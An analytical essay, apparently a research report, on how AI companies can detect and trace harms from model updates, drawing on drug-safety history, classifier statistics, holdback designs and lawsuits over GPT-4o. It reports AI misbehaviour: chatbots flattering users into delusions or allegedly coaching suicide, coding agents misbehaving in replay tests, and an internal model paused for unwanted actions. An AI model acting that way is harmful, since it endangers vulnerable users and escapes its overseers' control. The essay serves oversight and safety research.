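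The second review helps most during a staged rollout. If the new version has a million conversations a day and the company already knows the old version's flag rate precisely, the first classifier alone would need about 14 weeks to detect the doubling reliably, even with no drift. Adding the second review would shorten that to about two and a half days.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the first classifier, but two language models may well misclassify the same role-play. Swapping one judge for another is a useful check only if the judges differ enough. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies, and worried that it might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

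People therefore have to check some of the flags that remain after the second review, ideally without knowing which version produced them. In the example, about 45% of the old version's remaining flags are real. If the harm has doubled, 62% of the new version's are real, and reviewers would probably see the difference after reading 200 flagged conversations from each version. If the extra flags come from drift, the new version's share of real flags will be almost the same as the old version's or slightly lower.

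Labs can't read all of their traffic. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a harm occurs, but not to find the individual cases when every one matters. If one conversation in ten million seeks serious help with a biological weapon, 100 million conversations would contain ten real cases. The first classifier would find about nine of them, along with 100,000 false flags. The second review would leave about eight real cases and 1,000 false ones, which a small team could read.

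Checking flagged conversations reveals nothing about the cases the classifier missed, so the company also has to audit conversations it did not flag. In the example, there are only 100 missed cases, or about one per million unflagged conversations, so a random audit of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. The company would do better to sample heavily where misses are likely, such as among conversations that scored just below the threshold, and then weight the results to represent all traffic.

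Testers can also look for misses by creating known cases and checking whether the system reacts. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links the accounts, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the assessment, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media added that alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. The test can't show whether OpenAI's classifiers failed to detect the conversations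 or detected them without triggering an alert. OpenAI could find out by running the same test internally.

### Harms that nobody has defined

A classifier needs a definition of the problem it is meant to detect. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud and foreign influence operations, not for users losing touch with reality. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an attempt to find problems without defining them first. AI models search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused it, and group the problems they find so that staff can see patterns.

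Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one case, ChatGPT misunderstood an ambiguous request for a short program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user came back annoyed that all their data was gone. The method also detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including GPT-5's less friendly tone, without instructions to look for them. It could therefore help find unexpected faults in an update.

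Monitoring for worsening mood can miss harmful conversations because some of them make people happy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a distorted view of reality. Someone who has come to believe they are a prophet may show no worsening of mood until much later, perhaps in a different conversation, or may never show it in writing.

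### What the company can't see

The most important outcomes happen offline. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died. In such a case the company has the best record of the person's state of mind, but it sees only that the account has become inactive, as many do when users lose interest. To learn which users came to harm, a company would have to link its records to health data.

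Harms that develop slowly are hard to detect even in a lab's own records, because most of these methods grade one conversation at a time. In May 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT now writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious danger, which it keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. These notes are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, but similar notes could also help OpenAI count users whose condition is getting worse.

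Much of the published research also leaves out users who don't let the company train on their conversations. Sheahan excluded them, as did OpenAI's work on replaying conversations. These users may differ from others, since someone with a painful secret has a good reason to opt out. According to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, OpenAI still uses automated tools and human reviewers to look for misuse in these users' conversations.

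Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their data. If one of them runs a companion app on the company's model, the sample may be missing the riskiest conversations. The company could run a classifier on each message as it passes through and keep only a count of those flagged, but it could not check the flags afterwards or regrade the conversations with a better classifier. It has no such count for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Its best option may be to compare model versions in its own product and assume that downloaded copies behave similarly, although users can retrain them or remove their filters.

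Outside researchers have less data than any company. They can make rough forecasts from old public conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the rest. To monitor agents independently, outside researchers would therefore need either access to company records or much better public data.

### The privacy objection

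People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would object to a company searching those conversations for signs of mental illness. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had used Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, which led to a human review and then police involvement. Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

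If users expect this, those in the most trouble may stop mentioning their problems or move to an app that nobody monitors. That would be bad for them and would make the measurement misleading, because the share of users in visible distress would fall while users' actual condition stayed the same or got worse.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a company can find a bad update without identifying users. It needs to know only the model version, the date, the kind of problem and perhaps the user's age group, whereas it would need a name to call the police or alert a parent. The company could keep the system for detecting bad updates separate from the one for responding to individual users, with different rules on who sees the results, and promise not to use the statistics to act against individuals.

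To protect users' privacy, Akpinar and colleagues propose a detector that grades the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. They want companies to encrypt the results, restrict access to them and delete them when they are no longer needed, and they warn against using a flag to judge a particular user. Anthropic's study similarly gave researchers summaries that each covered many conversations. These measures make monitoring much less intrusive, but a chatbot's reply often repeats what the user has just confessed.

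The harder conflict is over human review. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing classifiers on artificial and public conversations so that staff don't routinely read private ones. But they acknowledge that a classifier's scores may be less reliable on real traffic. When a harm is rare, even a tiny change in the classifier's error rate can hide a doubling in the harm's frequency, so somebody has to read some real conversations.

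A company could ask users to let trained reviewers read their flagged conversations. If 1% of a billion weekly users agreed, the company would have ten million volunteers, enough to measure the classifier's error rate for each version. Volunteers might have fewer secrets than other people, so the company would still have to guess how well the results applied to everyone else. Detecting slow harms would require more from volunteers, because a reviewer might need to read months of one person's conversations to see a delusion develop.

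## How can a harm be traced to the update?

When a harm is already common among a product's users, thousands of extra cases can look ordinary. This happened with Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). Regulators and researchers argued for years over whether it caused heart attacks. An AI company that sees more suicides or delusions after an update would face much the same argument.

### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

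The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. It was less likely to damage the stomach than older painkillers of the same family, such as naproxen. Many people with arthritis are old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor whose 68-year-old patient had one could blame age, smoking or blood pressure. Heart attacks therefore did not lead doctors to look for an unusual cause the way thalidomide's injuries had.

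The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to study stomach damage. The trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel injuries. But 0.5% of the people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* With about 4,000 people in each group, that is roughly 20 heart attacks compared with 4.

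VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs might have arisen because rofecoxib caused them or because naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen was protective. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. It might have explained part of the difference, but VIGOR couldn't show how much.

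In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems, and researchers urged it to demand more safety testing. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA required only label warnings, which appeared in April 2002. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that an analysis published that year, which included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports, found a statistically significant increase in serious events caused by blood clots.

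A trial called APPROVe settled the matter. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths that sometimes become cancer, and this time the comparison was with a placebo. Among 2,586 patients, 46 of those taking rofecoxib had clot-related events such as heart attacks, compared with 26 of those taking the placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The higher risk appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

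*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by David Graham and colleagues that rofecoxib may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. If that is even roughly right, a randomised trial with 20 extra events settled whether the drug caused harm, when tens of thousands of extra events among ordinary patients had not.

Like VIGOR, a comparison of a new model version with the old one can't by itself show which of the two caused a difference. If suicides are more common among users of the new version, the new version may be encouraging suicidal people, or the old one may have been unusually good at persuading them to get help. This hardly affects the choice between the two versions, since the new one is worse either way. It matters more if the rates are equal, because both versions could be harmful. The version that OpenAI restored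 in the April 2025 rollback was also too flattering, so a later version could have matched it and still been dangerous.

### Tracing a single case

To judge whether a drug harmed a particular patient, doctors ask whether the symptoms eased when the patient stopped taking it (a dechallenge) and returned when the patient started again (a rechallenge). A rash that fades within days and comes back with the next tablet is strong evidence that the drug caused it.

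In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues turned questions like these into a points scale that doctors still use. A reaction gets 2 points if it began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it eased when they stopped and 2 if it returned when they resumed. It loses a point if something else could have caused it. The scale has ten questions, and the link is rated "definite" for a total of 9 or more, "probable" for 5 to 8 and "possible" for 1 to 4.

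In the case of the man whose sister reported that a chatbot had chosen him for a mission, the delusion began after his account moved to a new version (2 points). If it faded in hospital, where he had no access to the chatbot, that adds 1. But he had lost his job and was hardly sleeping, which could have made him ill without the chatbot, so this subtracts 1. The total is 2, or "possible". The point for recovery is doubtful, because the hospital probably also gave him medicine and made sure he slept. No doctor could ethically give him the suspect version again to see whether the delusion returned, and if he had died, there would have been no recovery to observe either.

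Published cases have the same weakness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's psychosis and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that such reports show symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, which can suggest a mechanism but cannot establish that one caused the other.

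A company learns more from stopping and restarting an update when it does so for many users at once. If harmful replies drop within hours of a rollback and rise again when the company re-releases the update, the update almost certainly caused them. Users' illness does not follow the version so closely. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Someone who became deluded under the bad version could still be deluded a month after the rollback.

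### Comparing people with others and with themselves

A case-control study starts with people who have come to harm and compares their earlier exposure with that of similar people who haven't. Researchers used this method to confirm the danger of RotaShield. For an update, they might find 100 chatbot users who went into hospital with psychosis during a staged rollout, and 400 users of the same age, sex and country who did not. If 40 of the patients and 80 of the others had been using the new version, the odds ratio is:

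(40/60) / (80/320) ≈ 2.7

Because psychosis is rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks. If the two groups are otherwise alike, users of the new version were about 2.7 times as likely to fall ill.

The study needs the records of 500 people instead of millions. But somebody has to find out which version each person was using, and usually only the company can. The study also has to cover a period when both versions were in use.

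People of the same age and sex can still differ in ways that nobody recorded. A self-controlled study avoids this problem by comparing each person's exposed periods with their own unexposed periods. Suppose a company gives every user the new version for 4 weeks out of 12, at different times for different users, and 60 of them are hospitalized with psychosis during the 12 weeks. If the version made no difference, about 20 of them should be hospitalized while using it. If 36 are, and the other 24 are hospitalized while not using it, there are 9 cases per exposed week and 3 per unexposed week, so the risk has tripled.

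This comparison cancels out whatever stays the same about a person, such as family history or childhood, but not things that change. Losing a job, for example, could lead a man both to talk to a chatbot all night and to become ill. The method is better suited to sudden events like seizures than to delusions, which may begin in one period and come to a doctor's attention in the next. Deaths also need special statistical treatment, because someone who dies has no later weeks to compare.

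### Holdback groups and staggered rollouts

A holdback group gives a stronger comparison, because the company chooses at random which users stay on the earlier version. With millions of people in each group, both will contain about the same share of people who are lonely, have schizophrenia or have just lost a job, even if the company doesn't know who they are. If 60 of ten million users on the new version come to harm, against 40 of ten million in the holdback group, about a third of the cases on the new version are excess cases. Chance alone would produce a gap that large just under 5% of the time.

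The company should count people in the group it assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. Some distressed users will stop using the new version or switch to another model. If the company drops them from the analysis, the new version will look safer than it is.

A holdback also has to last longer than the harm takes to develop, and two weeks is too short for a delusion that builds over two months. A company that updates its model every few weeks could keep a small group on a version from three months earlier while everyone else gets several updates. This would measure the combined effect of those updates but not identify the harmful one. For separate parts, such as filters and lines in the system prompt, the company could withhold a different change from each of several small groups. It can't easily do this with training, because each round builds on the last.

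One ethical objection to holdbacks is that they keep some users on a worse version so that the company can learn from them. This is hard to defend when the update fixes a known danger, so urgent safety fixes should probably go to everyone. For ordinary updates, nobody knows in advance which version is safer, and users who get the new one take a risk too.

A staggered rollout gives the update to different groups, such as countries, on different dates, without randomizing the order. In a made-up example, Canada gets an update in March and Australia in April. During March, psychiatric admissions among users rise from 50 a week to 80 in Canada, and from 40 to 44 in Australia. Australia's 10% rise cannot come from the update, which it doesn't have yet. If Canada had followed the same trend, it would have had 55 admissions a week, so the estimated excess is 25 a week.

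This is weaker evidence than a holdback would give, because something else could have happened in Canada in March. If admissions in Australia also jump in April, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation, and each further country with the same pattern adds to the evidence. The company could improve the comparison by randomizing the order of the countries, although a few dozen countries will never be as evenly balanced as millions of individual users.

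### Giving both versions the same conversation

To test whether an update caused a harm, an AI company can give the old and new versions of the model the same conversation. Engineers take the conversation up to just before the worrying reply, restore the original system prompt, memory and settings, and have each version write the next reply many times. Graders who don't know which version wrote which reply then mark the harmful ones.

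Suppose the old version gives 2 harmful replies in 1,000 samples and the new version gives 40. The share of the new version's harmful replies that is attributable to the change is:

(40 − 2) / 40 = 0.95

About 95% of the harms seen after the update would not have occurred at the old rate. This estimate is uncertain because the old version produced only two cases. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per 1,000, which would lower the share to about 82%. More samples would narrow this range.

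The difference also grows over a long conversation. If a user sends 50 similar messages and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10% with the old version and 87% with the new one.

OpenAI has compared versions in this way with its coding agents. It first used GPT-5.4 to replay employees' sessions with that model, and the rates of misbehaviour were roughly the same as in the real sessions. In tests before release, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Without the GPT-5.4 replay, OpenAI could not have ruled out the simulation as the cause of the difference.

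The choice of conversations can bias the result. If engineers replay only conversations in which the new version behaved badly, they will miss those in which the old one would have been worse. They should also replay a random sample and some conversations that led to complaints about the old version. All of this requires a working copy of the old version, including its prompts, filters and serving software, so a company that deletes these can no longer run the test.

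Harm is harder to trace in long conversations. By the two hundredth message, the text is full of the new version's flattery, and the old version may continue in the same tone. If the old version gives 30 harmful replies at that point and the new one gives 40, the formula attributes only 25% of the new version's harmful replies to the update, even though the update may have steered the conversation toward them weeks earlier. Engineers can partly correct for this by also restarting the conversation from earlier points, including the last message before the user moved to the new version. But the user's later messages responded to the new version, so another model has to play the user from there, and it may not react as the person would have.

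### From a harmful reply to a death

The 95% applies to replies. The update caused a smaller share of the deaths that followed such replies, because some of those people would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. If a safe reply would have saved one in three of the people who died, the update would account for about 0.95 × 1/3, or 32%, of the deaths. The one in three is invented, and a replay can't provide the real figure because it doesn't involve a person.

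Without estimating the effect of each reply, researchers can use a holdback group to find out whether more people died with the update, but not which deaths it caused. Replaying the conversations might help identify those deaths, since the update is a less likely cause where the old and new versions give similar replies from every starting point.

### Memory, mixed versions and heavy users

Few people use only one version of a chatbot, so several versions may have contributed to a delusion that grew over months. Researchers can check whether the risk rises soon after a switch to a particular version, or with the number of days spent on it. With only a handful of cases, though, explanations that blame different versions will usually fit the evidence about equally well.

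Stored memory can carry the effects of one version into the next. If a bad version saves a note that the user has a sacred mission, then after a rollback the earlier version will read that note at the start of every conversation. The harm then continues, so the update appears not to have caused it. Engineers can test for this by replaying a conversation with and without the note. If the earlier version gives 2 harmful replies per 1,000 without the note and 15 with it, the company should deal with the note as well as the model.

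The people most at risk may also use chatbots the most. In the invented example below, the update has no effect on anyone, but heavy users get it sooner because they open the app more often.

| | Users who come to harm, per million | Share of old version's users | Share of new version's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Heavy users | 10 | 10% | 30% |
| Harm per million users of that version | | 1.9 | 3.7 |

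The new version appears almost twice as dangerous. Comparing heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users would remove the difference. But the company has to classify people by their use before the update. If the update turns some light users into heavy ones and harms them in the process, classifying them by their current use would hide part of that harm.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

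Courts now have to decide what caused individual deaths, mostly without any of these comparisons. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached Adam in planning his suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. Their lawyer said the case would examine whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

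OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) gives the company's reasons: ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

Even if OpenAI's facts are right, its conclusion could be wrong. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still do serious harm in its other replies. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they could also have made him easier to harm. Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only one.

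The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT overly flattering cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. His family's case is about GPT-4o more generally, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. If OpenAI has kept the older models, experts could rerun Adam's conversations on GPT-4o's predecessor and on each version of GPT-4o that he used. That would show whether the launch or a later update made harmful replies more common in his conversations, but not whether he would otherwise have lived.

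In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025).

A suit filed that December makes a more specific claim about a version change. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Fortune (2025) reports that it also alleges Soelberg was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after the launch of GPT-4o. His illness could have worsened on its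 own over the same months, so comparing his condition before and after the launch would prove little. Replaying his conversations on the previous model would be more informative.

The lawsuits differ in how many other explanations there are for the harm. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026 over a suicide attempt, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his manic thinking. In October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is accurate, it strengthens the case against ChatGPT, though by less than it seems, because some people who die by suicide hide their distress from everyone around them.

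In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of the cases together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases described in the motion. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a separate suit over the Soelberg killings. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the attorneys general's accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

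On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

These cases can't show how often GPT-4o caused harm, because families and lawyers decide which ones to bring. They may still produce useful evidence, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order a company to hand over internal documents. These might include test results and records of which version answered each message.

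### What psychiatric records can show

Health records cover people who never sue or report anything. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any they disagreed on. They concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients, most commonly by worsening delusions, in 11 cases. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania.

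The study shows that doctors and nurses in an ordinary health service are seeing such cases, and what kinds of harm they describe, but it can't show how common the harm is. The 38 cases are about 0.07% of the patients, but staff often don't ask about chatbots, and in Aarhus University's *New research* the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The cases are also 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but that is probably far too high an estimate for all users, since staff have more reason to record chatbot use when it seems to be causing trouble.

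The study also doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm, as the researchers acknowledge. It has no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots, and worsening delusions may themselves lead people to use one. The number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly over the period. Østergaard thinks part of the rise came from growing staff awareness, so even a jump just after a model release would be hard to interpret.

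Ehud Reiter argues in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that data from health services are probably the best way to get a representative picture of chatbot harm. These data would be more useful for tracing harms to updates if they recorded which chatbot a patient used and when, as hospital records usually do for drugs. Drug records allowed researchers to compare heart attacks among people who took rofecoxib with those among people who took something else. The Danish search, by contrast, could only find cases where somebody had mentioned a chatbot.

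Psychiatric staff could ask patients which chatbot they use and when their symptoms began. With a patient's consent, the company could supply the dates when the account changed version, and researchers could compare each person's time on different versions. The Danish researchers found an average of just over one case a month in one region, so collecting 40 cases during a version's three weeks of use would take about 50 regions of that size.

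## When should an update be rolled back, and what does a rollback cost?

Proving that an update harmed people can take longer than the update would normally stay in use. A company that suspects a serious harm must therefore either roll back an update that may be harmless or risk leaving a dangerous one in place while it investigates. Drug regulators face the same choice and have usually acted without proof.

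### The evidence behind 462 drug withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviews medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of suspected harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, it records the best evidence available before the first withdrawal.

| Best evidence at the time | Share of withdrawals |
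|---|---|
| Case reports and similar weak evidence | 71% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works | 12% |
| Non-randomised comparisons | 9% |
| Randomised trials | 6% |
| Systematic reviews of several studies | 1% |

Regulators and manufacturers now rely less on case reports when withdrawing drugs. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group contains only 26 drugs.

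Decisions to withdraw drugs were slow even when the evidence was weak. The median delay between the first published report of a harm and the drug's first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Over the decades, first reports have come sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the delay between report and withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. Better surveillance of AI updates could likewise detect signals sooner without speeding up rollbacks if companies haven't decided how to respond to them.

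Countries also reached different decisions. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. European countries withdrew 309 and African countries 63, partly because many African countries had weak systems for monitoring drugs. The researchers did not know where each drug had been sold, so some countries that appear to disagree may never have had the drug. Their review also includes only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how often similar reports were false alarms or how many withdrawals were mistakes.

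### Natalizumab, 2004 to 2006

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In trials before approval, it cut relapses by 66% compared with a placebo, according to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*. On 18 February 2005, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA about two trial patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills and has no known treatment. One had died. Biogen Idec suspended sales ten days later.

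Nobody yet knew whether the drug was responsible. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, from March 2005, explains why two cases among about 8,000 patients were still enough to act on. PML almost never affects people with normal immune systems, and doctors knew of no cases in people with multiple sclerosis, so the background rate was close to zero. In addition, about 5,000 of the 8,000 had received at most a few doses, while both people with PML had taken the drug for more than two years. Only about 1,100 trial patients had taken it for that long, so the rate among them was two in 1,100, or about 1.8 per 1,000.

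A third case, also fatal, was found in a patient with Crohn's disease. Biogen Idec re-examined the trial participants and found no others. In March 2006 all 12 advisers on a committee voted to bring natalizumab back, although five opposed recommending it as a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times. The FDA agreed in June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency called the decision very rare and acknowledged that the drug would cause more deaths.

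The June 2006 edition of *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out the strict conditions the FDA attached. Natalizumab was now for patients who had responded badly to other treatments, and they could not combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system. Every patient had to register, have a brain scan before starting and see a doctor after three and six months. Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, describe how the FDA's neurology division enforced these rules. A nurse had to complete a checklist before each infusion, and the company generally sent no more of the drug for a patient until it had received the last checklist.

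Because the register covered everyone who took natalizumab in the United States, the FDA could calculate the rate of PML and see who was most at risk. The risk was higher after two years of treatment and in people who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Researchers later found that it was also higher in patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML. According to *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics*, the risk is below 0.1 per 1,000 without the antibodies and up to 23 per 1,000 with all three risk factors. A permanent ban would have denied the drug to many people who could take it fairly safely.

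It is less clear how much the programme itself protected patients. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to test for the antibodies or report the results. Jones and Katz ended their presentation on the programme by asking whether it really helps.

Suspending the drug also exposed patients to more relapses. *Course of relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis before, during and after natalizumab* (2011) found that patients averaged 0.08 relapses a year on the drug and 0.35 after stopping. At those rates, 15 months without it would lead to about 340 extra relapses per 1,000 patients and prevent perhaps two cases of PML. That comparison is very rough, but it shows why the advisers could reasonably vote for a drug they expected to kill some of its users.

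*Disease activity return during natalizumab treatment interruption in patients with multiple sclerosis* (O'Connor, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) examines relapses in 1,866 patients after the suspension. The relapse rate peaked between four and seven months, but was no higher than the rate among patients who had taken a placebo in the original trials. However, *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* cites small studies suggesting that the disease may come back worse than before in 10% to 40% of people who stop taking the drug.

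Some of the harm from the suspension may have continued after it ended. In *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, Kerger, Bernal and colleagues (2016) report that the number of patients on natalizumab remained well below expectations after the drug returned. The researchers blame a lasting stigma, but doctors also had good reasons to prescribe the drug less once they knew about its deadly side effect.

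### Steps short of a rollback

Regulators can respond to a signal in several ways before they withdraw a drug, and an AI company has an equivalent for each.

| Response | Example for a drug | Equivalent for an AI update |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | New text on the label, or a letter to doctors | A line in the system prompt against the behaviour, and a notice to users |
| Restriction by user group | Natalizumab only for patients who did badly on other treatments | Rerouting sensitive conversations, turning off memory, or limiting access to adults |
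| Extra monitoring | Registration and a checklist before each infusion | A larger holdback group, and human review of more flagged conversations |
| Suspension | Natalizumab from February 2005 to June 2006 | Switching the update off while engineers look for the cause |
| Withdrawal | Rofecoxib in 2004 | A permanent rollback |

An instruction to the model is probably more useful than a warning to users, because drug labels work when doctors read them, but few chatbot users read release notes. A company can add the instruction by changing the system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did while it prepared the April 2025 rollback. But the model may not follow the new instruction reliably in a long conversation, and adding it is itself an update that can cause new faults.

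Rerouting protects a particular group without changing the product for everyone else. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user chose (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Rerouting works well when the danger is concentrated in conversations that a classifier can recognise. If the classifier catches 90% of them, the other 10% stay with the suspect model, and these may be the ones in which a user sounds cheerful while becoming deluded. Rerouting also angered users who had deliberately chosen a different model.

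Limiting access gives a company time to learn from real use. In 2026, OpenAI paused an internal model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, and later restored limited access under closer monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

These steps don't have to come in order of severity. Biogen Idec suspended natalizumab in February 2005, before anyone had restricted its use, because nobody knew which patients were in danger. An AI company that sees extra deaths after an update but can't tell which users are at risk may also have to suspend the update first. The company can restrict it instead once it finds, for example, that the harm occurs only when memory is on.

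### When a weak signal is enough

A simple rule can help a company decide. Let p be the probability that the signal is real. Let H be the excess harm that would occur while the company waits for better evidence, if the signal is real, and C the harm that reverting would do over the same period. The company should revert if:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 40 users a week die by suicide within a day of using a chatbot, and that families or doctors report 6% of the deaths. The company would then expect an average of 4.8 reports every two weeks. In the two weeks after an update, it receives nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 5.6% of the time, so an ordinary test with a 5% threshold would not raise an alarm.

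To find p, the company needs to know how likely nine reports would be if the update had doubled the deaths. It would then expect 9.6 reports. For counts of rare, independent events, nine reports are this many times as likely with a doubling as without one:

(9.6/4.8)⁹ × e^(−4.8) ≈ 4.2

The company also needs an estimate of how often updates are this dangerous. If one in 100 is, the odds that this update was that dangerous were 1 to 99 before the reports arrived. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives about 4.2 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

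Suppose the company needs three more weeks to be reasonably sure. If the doubling is real, it would cause 120 excess deaths in that time. There is a 4% chance that it is real, so the expected toll of waiting is 0.04 × 120, or about five deaths. If the earlier version gives slightly worse medical advice, and using it for those three weeks would cause two deaths, the company should revert, even though the update is probably harmless.

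The answer would be different for a drug that keeps people alive and has no good substitute. In the table, the signal stays the same and only the loss from reverting changes.

| | Excess deaths while waiting, if the signal is real | Deaths caused by reverting | Revert if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update with a safe earlier version | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
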